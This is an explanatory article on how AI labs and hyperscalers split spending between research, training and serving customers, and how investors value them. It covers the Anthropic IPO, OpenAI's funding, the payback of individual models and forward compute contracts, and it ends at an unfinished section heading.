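# AI research spending and shareholder returns: how AI companies allocate capital and how investors value them

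## Why research spending and shareholder returns can conflict

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, must rent or buy chips, run experiments for months and train a model well before it earns anything or they know how many people will pay to use it. Shareholders put up much of the money, either directly or by going without cash that the company could have paid them. They earn a return when the company pays dividends or buys back its shares, or when the share price rises. A company that spends on research has less cash to pay out today, but hopes for a higher share price later. Whether shareholders gain depends on how much the research will earn, how soon, and what else they could have done with the money.

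### Two kinds of company

A standalone lab is a company whose main business is AI models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A hyperscaler is a very large operator of data centers that also has other profitable businesses. The hyperscalers discussed here are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They can pay for AI with income from advertising, online retail or office software, while a standalone lab can get money only from its AI customers and its investors.

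All four hyperscalers have traded on the stock market for years. Anthropic joined them on November 19, 2026, a day after it priced its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97 and that the offering raised roughly $81 billion, a record. Existing holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, so Anthropic itself received about $79 billion before fees.

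OpenAI is still private. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) announced that the company had sent the US securities regulator a draft S-1, the form a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI did not set a date for the listing. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, thought mid- to late 2027 was the realistic window. On December 2, Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had since moved its expected listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

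xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded, fits neither description well. It is part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An investor who wants a stake in xAI has to buy the rockets too, and the SpaceX share price is therefore a poor guide to what investors think of its AI research.

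### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to produce a model. Research compute covers all development, including experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model for its users. If a lab spends $10 on a model's final training run, $30 on the experiments and failures that led up to it, and $60 on answering customers' questions, its training compute costs $10, its research compute $40 and its inference compute $60. Customers pay for the inference compute as they use the model, but they pay for the research compute only if the model is good enough to sell for more than it costs to run.

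Three accounting terms describe how such spending affects shareholders. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, which a company deducts from profit over several years. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Those changes can be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced a loss of about $80 billion at Anthropic to the revaluing of notes, in a half-year when cash flow was positive. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, or roughly what the company could pay to investors.

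Suppose a company buys servers for $100 and expects them to last five years. They bring in $70 of revenue a year and cost $40 a year to run. Leaving out interest and taxes, the accounts look like this:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $70 | $70 | $350 |
| Running costs | $40 | $40 | $200 |
| Yearly charge for the servers | $20 | $20 | $100 |
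| **Operating profit** | **$10** | **$10** | **$50** |
| Capital expenditure | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−$70** | **$30** | **$50** |

Operating profit and free cash flow add up to the same total over the life of the servers, but they differ by $80 in the first year. If the company buys another $100 of servers every year on the same terms, it reports a growing operating profit from the start but has negative free cash flow for three years. A profitable company that keeps expanding can therefore have very little cash to distribute to shareholders. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, that Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, while its free cash flow was $1.2 billion.

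The four hyperscalers spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). For 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) listed plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, which add up to as much as $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gave a similar total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Analysts' average forecast of 2026 spending by these four companies and Oracle, another big builder of data centers, rose from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. The analysts expected the five companies'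 yearly capital expenditure to grow by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their yearly cash from operations to grow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra investment for each extra dollar of operating cash. All these figures include spending unrelated to AI, because the companies do not consistently disclose the AI part.

### When waiting pays

Large spending and thin cash flow are not in themselves bad for shareholders. To judge that, an investor has to compare money spent now with money received years later, and the standard tool is present value. A dollar that arrives in seven years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require, used to convert future cash into today's value. If C is the cash a company expects, T the number of years until it arrives and r the discount rate,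 then the present value is

PV = C / (1 + r)^T

Suppose a research project costs $100 now and brings in $300 in seven years. At a discount rate of 12%, the $300 is worth about $136 today ($300 ÷ 1.12^7), so the project is worth about $36 after its cost. At 18%, the $300 is worth only about $94, and the project loses about $6. Comparing the project with a dividend gives the same result. If the company had paid the $100 to shareholders instead, an investor earning 12% a year would have about $221 after seven years, which is less than the project's $300, but an investor earning 18% would have about $319. The two choices break even at a rate of about 17%.

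A delay can also make the project unprofitable. If the $300 arrives in ten years instead of seven, the project loses about $3 even at 12%. This matters for AI research because discoveries can't be scheduled. The amount is uncertain too. In practice C is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, so an even chance of $600 or nothing also counts as $300. Investors usually ask for a higher rate on ventures this uncertain, which moves the calculation toward the 18% case.

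At 12%, though, profitable research is in shareholders' interests. A company that cancels the project to pay a $100 dividend leaves its shareholders $36 poorer. This holds even for a shareholder who needs the money next month. If other investors also expect the $300 and require 12%, they will pay $136 today for the right to it, and that shareholder can sell to them. Managers therefore only need to pick projects worth more than they cost, and do not need to know how patient each owner is.

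The argument is a good one, but it depends on several assumptions. Buyers in the market have to know what the managers know and be willing to wait. The company has to be able to pay its bills until year seven. And the managers have to be choosing projects for their present value. Each of these assumptions can fail at an AI company, which creates conflict between research spending and shareholder returns.

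### Where the interests part

Managers have a better idea than investors of whether the next model is going well, because they have seen the experiments. Suppose managers put the chance of receiving the $300 at 90%, while investors put it at 60%. At a 12% rate, the managers value the project at $22 after its cost and the investors value it at minus $19, and both calculations are correct given those odds. The managers could narrow the gap by publishing their results, but competitors would read them too. Saying that the research looks promising does not help much, since managers with a bad project would say the same. So the share price may fall when a company announces worthwhile spending, which gives managers who care about this year's share price a reason to cut it. Excited investors can also end up paying for research that the managers privately doubt.

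There are signs of such a gap in AI. Kitson reported that some critics of OpenAI's fundraising questioned the reliability of its non-binding spending commitments and its ambiguous annualized figures, which scale up a short period to a full year. Anthropic's prospectus gave investors far more information, but they still disagreed. On the first day of trading, its shares rose as high as $114.99 before closing about 16% lower, and one observer quoted by CBS News attributed the volatility partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. First-day trading is often volatile, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular, but it suggests that investors can still disagree considerably when they have a detailed prospectus.

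Even investors who agree on the forecasts can differ in how long they will wait. The investor at 12% wants the project, while the investor at 18% wants the dividend. Impatient investors can sell their shares, but that solves the problem only if there are enough patient buyers. Freddy Lavric, a trader at Winthrop Capital Management, told Murugaboopathy and Dogra in July 2026 that companies had two to three years to show that AI was raising revenue, margins and cash flow. A project that pays off in year seven would miss that deadline, even if its eventual return were high. The mismatch may be greatest at the hyperscalers, because many of their shareholders bought a different sort of business. Investors used to value these companies for revenue that could grow much faster than the capital behind it, as Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities noted in the same article, and AI ties that revenue to huge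 physical investment.

Some shareholders are willing to wait for profits. Amazon stayed unprofitable for years after its 1997 stock market listing, as Fortune (2026) noted when discussing OpenAI's losses. But people remember Amazon because its investors were eventually rewarded, so the example doesn't show how often that happens. A private company can also choose its investors. In its June announcement, OpenAI said one reason for taking its time was that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company." It did not name them, though long projects with nothing to show each quarter would be an obvious candidate.

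Outside funding can also run out before the research earns a return. A lab that needs $100 for a project but can raise only $60 should not count on 60% of the $300, because a model that never finishes training may earn nothing. Funding terms can change quickly too. In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December, according to Kitson, it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and some analysts thought it might have to go lower. Its latest reported quarterly operating loss was around $13.5 billion. At that pace, $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses. This is a rough estimate because operating losses exclude some cash costs and include non-cash charges.

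OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, so it is not about to run out of money. But a lower valuation would still hurt its shareholders, because the company would have to give new investors a larger share of future profits for each dollar it raises. Managers who fear a worse market next year may therefore sell shares before they need the cash, or drop long-term research for products that bring in revenue quickly. Either choice can cost existing owners some of the project's $36. Anthropic has more room. Mowshowitz reviewed its filing in October and counted $131 billion on hand, before the proceeds of the public offering. A hyperscaler can also use cash from its other businesses, which gives it an advantage over a standalone lab as long as AI spending does not absorb all of that cash.

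Finally, managers may pursue goals other than the value of the shares. In any industry, a manager may want the prestige of running a bigger company, and a scientist turned executive may want to make a discovery whether or not it is profitable. Such a manager might approve the $100 project even at an 18% discount rate, when shareholders would be better off with the dividend. Other goals can lead managers to spend less or give up revenue, for example by holding back a model they consider dangerous.

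Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. Buyers could read all this on the cover pages of the prospectus before they paid $83, and could offer less if they disliked it. But they could not assume that the directors would approve every project worth more than it costs, or turn down every project worth less.

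## How a lab divides computing power between research and customers

A lab can use an hour of chip time to answer customers' questions, which brings in money today, or to run an experiment that might improve its next model. Suppose the last dollar of compute it gives to customers earns $1.20, and the last dollar it gives to research will eventually earn $1.50. The lab should then move compute from customers to research until the last dollar earns the same in both uses. As compute moves, the return on research falls because researchers try their most promising ideas first, and the return from customers rises because the lab drops its least profitable work first.

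### A rule for research spending

A lab that can rent as many chips as it wants has an easier problem. It can serve every customer who pays more than the cost of serving them, and then only has to decide how much research to buy on top. Let R be its yearly research spending, and suppose that its revenue is

Revenue = a + b ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, every doubling of research adds the same amount of revenue, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. The number b measures how strongly revenue responds to research, and a covers everything else. If m is the gross margin, then profit after research is

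Profit = m(a + b ln(R)) − R

One more dollar of research adds mb/R to gross profit and costs $1. The two are equal when

R = mb

An extra dollar of research earns back more than a dollar below that level and less than a dollar above it. If doubling research spending adds $10 billion of revenue, b is 10 ÷ ln(2), or about 14.4, and a lab with a 60% margin should spend about $8.7 billion. Doubling that budget would cost another $8.7 billion but add only $6 billion of gross profit. Halving it would save $4.3 billion but reduce gross profit by $6 billion.

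The best research budget does not depend on *a*, so a large lab should not spend more on research than a small one just because it has more revenue. It should spend more only if its revenue also responds more strongly to research, which is likely, since a better model is worth more to a lab with more customers. The budget also depends heavily on the margin, and falls to $4.3 billion at a margin of 30%. Under this formula, a lab with a negative margin should spend nothing on research, yet Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2024, according to Tunguz in *Revenue per megawatt*. Its investors were betting that the margin would change, which a one-year formula cannot take into account.

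### Delay, rivals and scarce chips

Research also takes time to produce revenue. If the extra revenue arrives T years later and the discount rate is r, the best budget becomes mb ÷ (1 + r)^T. With a two-year wait, the $8.7 billion budget falls to about $6.9 billion at a 12% rate and $6.2 billion at 18%. The best budget is higher if the research keeps producing revenue for several years.

Competition can lead labs to spend more on research than is best for their owners as a group. Suppose that $6 billion of the $10 billion in revenue from each doubling comes from customers who leave a competitor, and that the competitor's research has the same effect. Each lab still does best to spend $8.7 billion, whatever the other does. But if both do, their gains from each other cancel out, and each doubling brings in only $4 billion of new revenue per lab. Both labs' owners would be better off if each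 lab spent about $3.5 billion, but neither lab can cut back alone without losing customers.

A shortage of chips raises the cost of research. At a 60% margin, a dollar of compute produces $2.50 of sales, which a lab that can't get more chips gives up when it moves that dollar to research. The best budget then falls from $8.7 billion to about $3.5 billion, assuming the shortage ends before the new model goes on sale. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Tunguz quotes, puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of power and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic can spend the difference on training, as Patel concludes, but at those figures each dollar of scarce compute it used for research could have brought in $3 to $5 of sales.

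Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor and C is research compute. If AI tools make researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 2.1 times. If compute also quadruples, progress speeds up four times. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. This follows if revenue is proportional to progress. But if each doubling of progress adds only a fixed amount of revenue, as in the rule above, more productive researchers raise a but do not change b, so the best amount of compute stays the same.

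All of this assumes that a lab knows b. In practice, it has only one history of its own spending and revenue, and many other things changed over the same period.

### What labs actually do

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from investor documents that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years." Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion, and combined training and research into about $5 billion of research compute, nearly three-quarters of the total. If OpenAI spread the cost over one year or three, the share would be 69% or 77%, so this assumption matters little. A larger problem is that the documents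 date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The same rule can be used to work out how much revenue research would have to add to justify OpenAI's 2024 research budget. Epoch considers a 50% margin on inference plausible for that year. At that margin, $5 billion of research maximizes profit only if b is $10 billion, meaning that each doubling of research adds about $6.9 billion of revenue. That is nearly twice OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives a revenue figure of about $13.1 billion for 2025, while OpenAI expected its spending on research compute to rise to about $9 billion. Research can't account for all of the added revenue, since ChatGPT would surely have gained some customers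 in 2025 even without a better model. Still, the 2024 budget was not obviously too large.

Very little of OpenAI's spending on research computing went to the final training runs that produced its released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the released models combined was roughly $500 million. The rest of the spending paid for work such as smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research.

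In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026), Denain and Wu added two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each released model, then calculated how many hours of rented chips that would require.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
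|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40% of the lab's final-run spending went on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Still, all three labs used most of their research compute for work other than final runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others.

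Less is known about the current split. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, but that total does not separate research from customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish the split regularly and let an independent auditor check it. Their sample disclosure, for a hypothetical lab, allots 19% of compute to serving customers and 64% to research on new capabilities.

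The best new evidence on final training runs comes from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a December 4 essay by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that this count includes the later stages of training. One reply to the post suggests that the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

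Denain and Wu's method gives a rough cost per model. On chips of the type they assume, running at 25% of top speed and renting for $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million. Their full ranges for speed and price give $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic uses other chips too, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. But a few hundred million dollars per model is very small compared with the roughly $800 billion of future compute that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's contracts, so most of that compute must be for customers and the rest of its research.

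Some of that research produces models that are not for sale. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for the small final runs, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding a more efficient way to train a model can take far more compute than using that method once.

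### Each model as its own business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab's losses can hide a series of profitable models. Amodei gave a simple example in a 2025 interview, which Dubach quotes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the lab also trains a $1 billion model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next one. If the third model also earns twice its cost, the figures are:

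| Year of training | Training cost | Revenue a year later | The model's own profit | The company's result in the year of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the company loses more each year because it is always paying to train a model ten times as expensive as the one it is selling. The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a 60% gross margin, the third model's $20 billion of revenue leaves $12 billion, and its profit falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. At 50% it breaks even, and at 30% it loses $4 billion. To break even, a model needs revenue equal to its training cost divided by its gross margin, which at 30% is more than three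 times the training cost.

The company's result in 2026 depends mostly on what it spends on the fourth model:

| Cost of the next model | Result without serving costs | Result at a 60% gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (ten times as much) | −$80 billion | −$88 billion |
| $30 billion (three times) | −$10 billion | −$18 billion |
| $20 billion (twice) | $0 | −$8 billion |
| $10 billion (no growth) | $10 billion | $2 billion |

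A lab could go from an $8 billion loss to a profit in a single year, without selling a better product, once its training costs stopped growing. One contributor to the discussion of the LessWrong essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* makes the same point in terms of compute. At a 50% margin, a lab that uses half its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it uses for research. But suppose the lab will have three times as much compute next year, will use half of it to serve customers, and wants to use that same amount for research now. That is one and a half times all the compute it has today, so it has to find outside money or rent extra capacity on worse terms.

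Growth in training costs will probably have to slow eventually. Yearly capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For labs to keep scaling as they have, computing capacity would have to be built even faster, which would require dramatic changes in the economy.

A lab that stopped on its own might not earn the profit in the table, because its models would go out of date sooner. Suppose customers switch to a rival's model after six months instead of twelve. The $10 billion model then brings in only $10 billion, which leaves $6 billion after serving costs and a loss of $4 billion. If the lab responds by training a new $10 billion model every six months, it spends $20 billion a year to earn $12 billion of gross profit, and the no-growth lab is back to an $8 billion loss. At a 60% margin, each model needs ten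 months on sale to recover its training cost.

### Did GPT-5 repay its development?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a claim similar to Amodei's. Sevilla and colleagues tested it on GPT-5, which they treat as OpenAI's leading model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from those four months. They estimated this at about $6 billion, since monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. For inference, they took a reported cost for the whole year and assumed that those months made up the same share of it as they did of the year's revenue. This gave about $4 billion, including the cost of free users.

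That left $2 billion, a gross margin of about 30% (90% confidence interval 25% to 45%). Staff, marketing and administration used nearly all of it. Microsoft was also entitled to about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, which probably resulted in a loss even before research spending.

One estimate of GPT-5's development costs starts in April 2025, when OpenAI released its previous major model, o3. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months between that release and GPT-5's. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it then earned $0.5 billion of gross profit a month for four months, recovering around 40% of that spending. At that rate, recovering all of it would have taken ten months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the model underlying GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release.

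These estimates are imprecise. The first version of the study, preserved in a repost called *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), put inference at $3.2 billion and the gross margin at 48%. Sevilla and colleagues revised both figures in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter. The conclusion holds under either version, since even the original $2.9 billion of gross profit fell well short of $5 billion.

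The definition of development cost matters more. If the final training run took a tenth of the $5 billion, the same share that final runs took of research compute in 2024, GPT-5 earned back the run's cost four times over. So Amodei and Altman are right about GPT-5 only if development cost means the final run alone. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Including experiments, though, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5.

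The broader measure is better for shareholders because a lab can't do the final run without first finding out what works. It is still rough, because some of the $5 billion will help later models and the total leaves out some earlier research that helped GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues also point out that a model that loses money isn't necessarily a bad investment, since it may attract customers and funding for a more profitable successor.

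Margins may have improved since then. Patel's figures for Anthropic imply a gross margin of 70% to 80% at best. But at a 70% margin, GPT-5's $6 billion of revenue would have left $4.2 billion, less than the $5 billion. GPT-5 also needed more time. Labs can gain time by updating a model instead of replacing it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, despite having almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and often most expensive stage of training. Each update gave customers a reason to stay without a comparable improvement in pretraining.

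### Falling prices and cheaper followers

Even a lab that stays ahead of its main rivals risks cheaper models catching up. The best open models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders by a year or less, even when they are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach gives the example of Qwen 3.5-35B, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with Claude's $3. Those benchmarks may miss much of what customers pay for, but such a large price difference gives customers a reason to test the cheaper model.

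Followers can spend less than leaders partly because they skip the leader's experiments. If nine-tenths of a leader's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, a competitor that learns which ideas worked can avoid much of that spending. It can read published papers, study how the leader's model behaves or train on its answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers do save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this pattern, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

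A follower limits how long a model can earn a high price. Falling prices also reduce what the model earns each month before the follower arrives. The $10 billion model brings in $1 billion of gross profit in its first month. If that monthly profit holds steady, the lab gets its money back in ten months. If it shrinks by 5% a month, payback takes between 13 and 14 months. If it shrinks by 10% a month, total profit approaches $10 billion but never reaches it.

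Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster than that. Dubach cites an Epoch estimate of a median 50-fold drop per year, or about 28% a month. If a model's price fell at that rate from its first day and usage stayed constant, its lifetime revenue would be only about 3.6 times its first month's revenue. But customers use more when prices fall, and the lab's own serving costs fall too. Many customers will also pay extra for the best model available, so a lab that keeps offering the best model does not have to match the falling price of last year's abilities.

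Customers do seem to pay extra for a modest lead. The LessWrong essay compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that costs about $3.48 per million output tokens, with the leading labs' flagship models, which cost $12 to $25, and concludes that the labs must be making a good profit on each answer. But a contributor to the discussion estimates that output from the largest models could cost 20 to 100 times as much to produce as DeepSeek's, in which case much of the price gap reflects higher costs. The comparison is therefore better evidence of customers' willingness to pay than of the labs' profits.

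Labs can also try to keep customers in ways that do not depend on having the newest model. Sevilla and colleagues mention business contracts, which are harder to leave than a chatbot subscription, and specialties such as Anthropic's focus on code. They estimate that advertising in ChatGPT could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Labs could also raise prices. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted in March that public investors would demand wider margins and that today's subsidized prices would not last, though higher prices would make the cheap followers more attractive.

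According to the essay, short-lived models can't bankrupt the whole industry. If money ran out everywhere, no lab could train a replacement, and the existing models would stay on sale long enough to repay their costs. Those models would no longer be overtaken, but followers would have time to catch up. The no-growth lab in the table earned its $2 billion at a 60% gross margin. If cheaper competitors forced it to cut prices until the margin was 50%, its usage would have to grow by a quarter for it to break even.

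## Contracts for computing power signed years ahead of revenue

A data center takes one to two years to build, so a lab has to choose its capacity long before it knows how many customers it will have. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic already had to decide on its capacity for 2027. He did not yet know whether its 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to sources.news' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*.

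Builders want an early commitment too, because a tenant's promise to pay lets them raise the money (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By June 30, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. It turns a sales forecast into a fixed cost. Suppose a lab expects $100 of sales next year and reserves $40 of compute to serve them. It keeps $60 if sales reach $100 but only $10 if they reach $50, and if they fall below $40, they won't cover the bill. A lab that paid only for the compute it used would owe $20 on sales of $50 and keep $30.

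Fixed costs have helped Anthropic so far. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about 200% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Anthropic attributed the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. If revenue falls, the same commitments take up a larger share of it. In the third quarter of 2026, compute cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of Anthropic's $17.0 billion in revenue. If revenue had been a quarter lower and the bill unchanged, the share would have been 78%.

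Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. It now offers discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years, which passes some of the risk to them.

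### How much capacity to order

The standard model for deciding how much computing power to contract for in advance is the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller orders papers in the morning without knowing how many will sell. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and unused computing time loses its value even sooner.

Let c be the cost of reserving a unit of capacity and r the revenue it earns if a customer uses it. Let F be the probability that demand falls below the capacity ordered. The last unit always costs c, but it earns r only if demand is high enough to reach it, so its expected revenue is r(1 − F). The company should keep ordering until the two are equal, which happens when

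F = (r − c) / r

The right-hand side is the gross margin on a unit that sells. At a 50% margin, a company should order enough for its median forecast, and at 60% it should order enough for the 60th percentile. In the second case, some capacity will sit idle more often than not, but this is still the better choice because an idle unit loses $0.40 for every $1 of revenue it could have earned, while a missing unit gives up $0.60 of profit.

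If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and each unit sells for $1 and costs $0.40, ordering 60 units gives the highest expected profit, $18. Ordering 50 or 70 units lowers the expected profit only to $17.50, but ordering 100, enough to meet the highest possible demand, lowers it to $10.

### Bankruptcy, resale and lost customers

The basic model counts a bad year only as a smaller profit or a loss, and leaves out that a lab with no savings goes bankrupt if its sales don't cover its bill. With an order of 60 units, the bill is $24, and there is a 24% chance that sales won't cover it. Each extra unit raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points. If bankruptcy would also destroy future business worth $50, each unit adds an expected cost of $0.20 on top of its price, and the best order falls to 40 units.

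Two other considerations raise the order. A lab may be able to resell capacity it does not need, for s per unit. It may also lose customers for good if it turns them away, at a cost of g in future profit for each unit it can't supply. Leaving bankruptcy aside, the rule becomes

F = (r − c + g) / (r + g − s)

| Assumption | Best order |
|---|---|
| 60% margin, nothing else | 60 |
| Bankruptcy would destroy $50 of future business | 40 |
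| Unused capacity resells for $0.10 a unit | 67 |
| Each unit of unmet demand costs $0.50 of future profit | 73 |
| Both resale and lost customers | 79 |

A lab can also use idle chips for research, so they have some value even without a buyer. The resale price is less dependable, because if demand for AI falls short across the industry, many companies will try to sell spare capacity at once.

Some evidence suggests that shortages annoy customers. Nick Patience reported that in a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits came from the plans customers had chosen, and the figures don't show how many customers left.

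Amodei has said that buying too little compute sends customers to competitors, while buying too much can bankrupt the company. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted his example in which Anthropic's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, from about $10 billion to $1 trillion, and the company buys $1 trillion of compute a year to match. If revenue then reached $800 billion instead, Amodei said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

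In that example, the company spends all of its hoped-for revenue on compute, so its margin is zero and under the newsvendor rule it would order almost nothing. At a 60% margin, it could serve $1 trillion of demand with $400 billion of compute, and $800 billion of revenue would easily cover the bill. But small errors in a growth rate this high become very large within two years. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion, and the company would be $150 billion short.

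Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic buys an amount of computing power it can be confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario." The rule seems meant to ensure that the company can pay its bills, which is how EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes its purpose. In the example above, the 10th percentile of demand is 10 units. A lab with no savings could therefore order only 25 units, and its expected profit would fall from $18 to about $12. With $14 in savings, it could order the full 60. With an 80% margin, it could order 50 without any savings, which fits Amodei's remark that the size of the buffer is "basically determined by my margins."

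Demand then exceeded the whole range Amodei had mentioned. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

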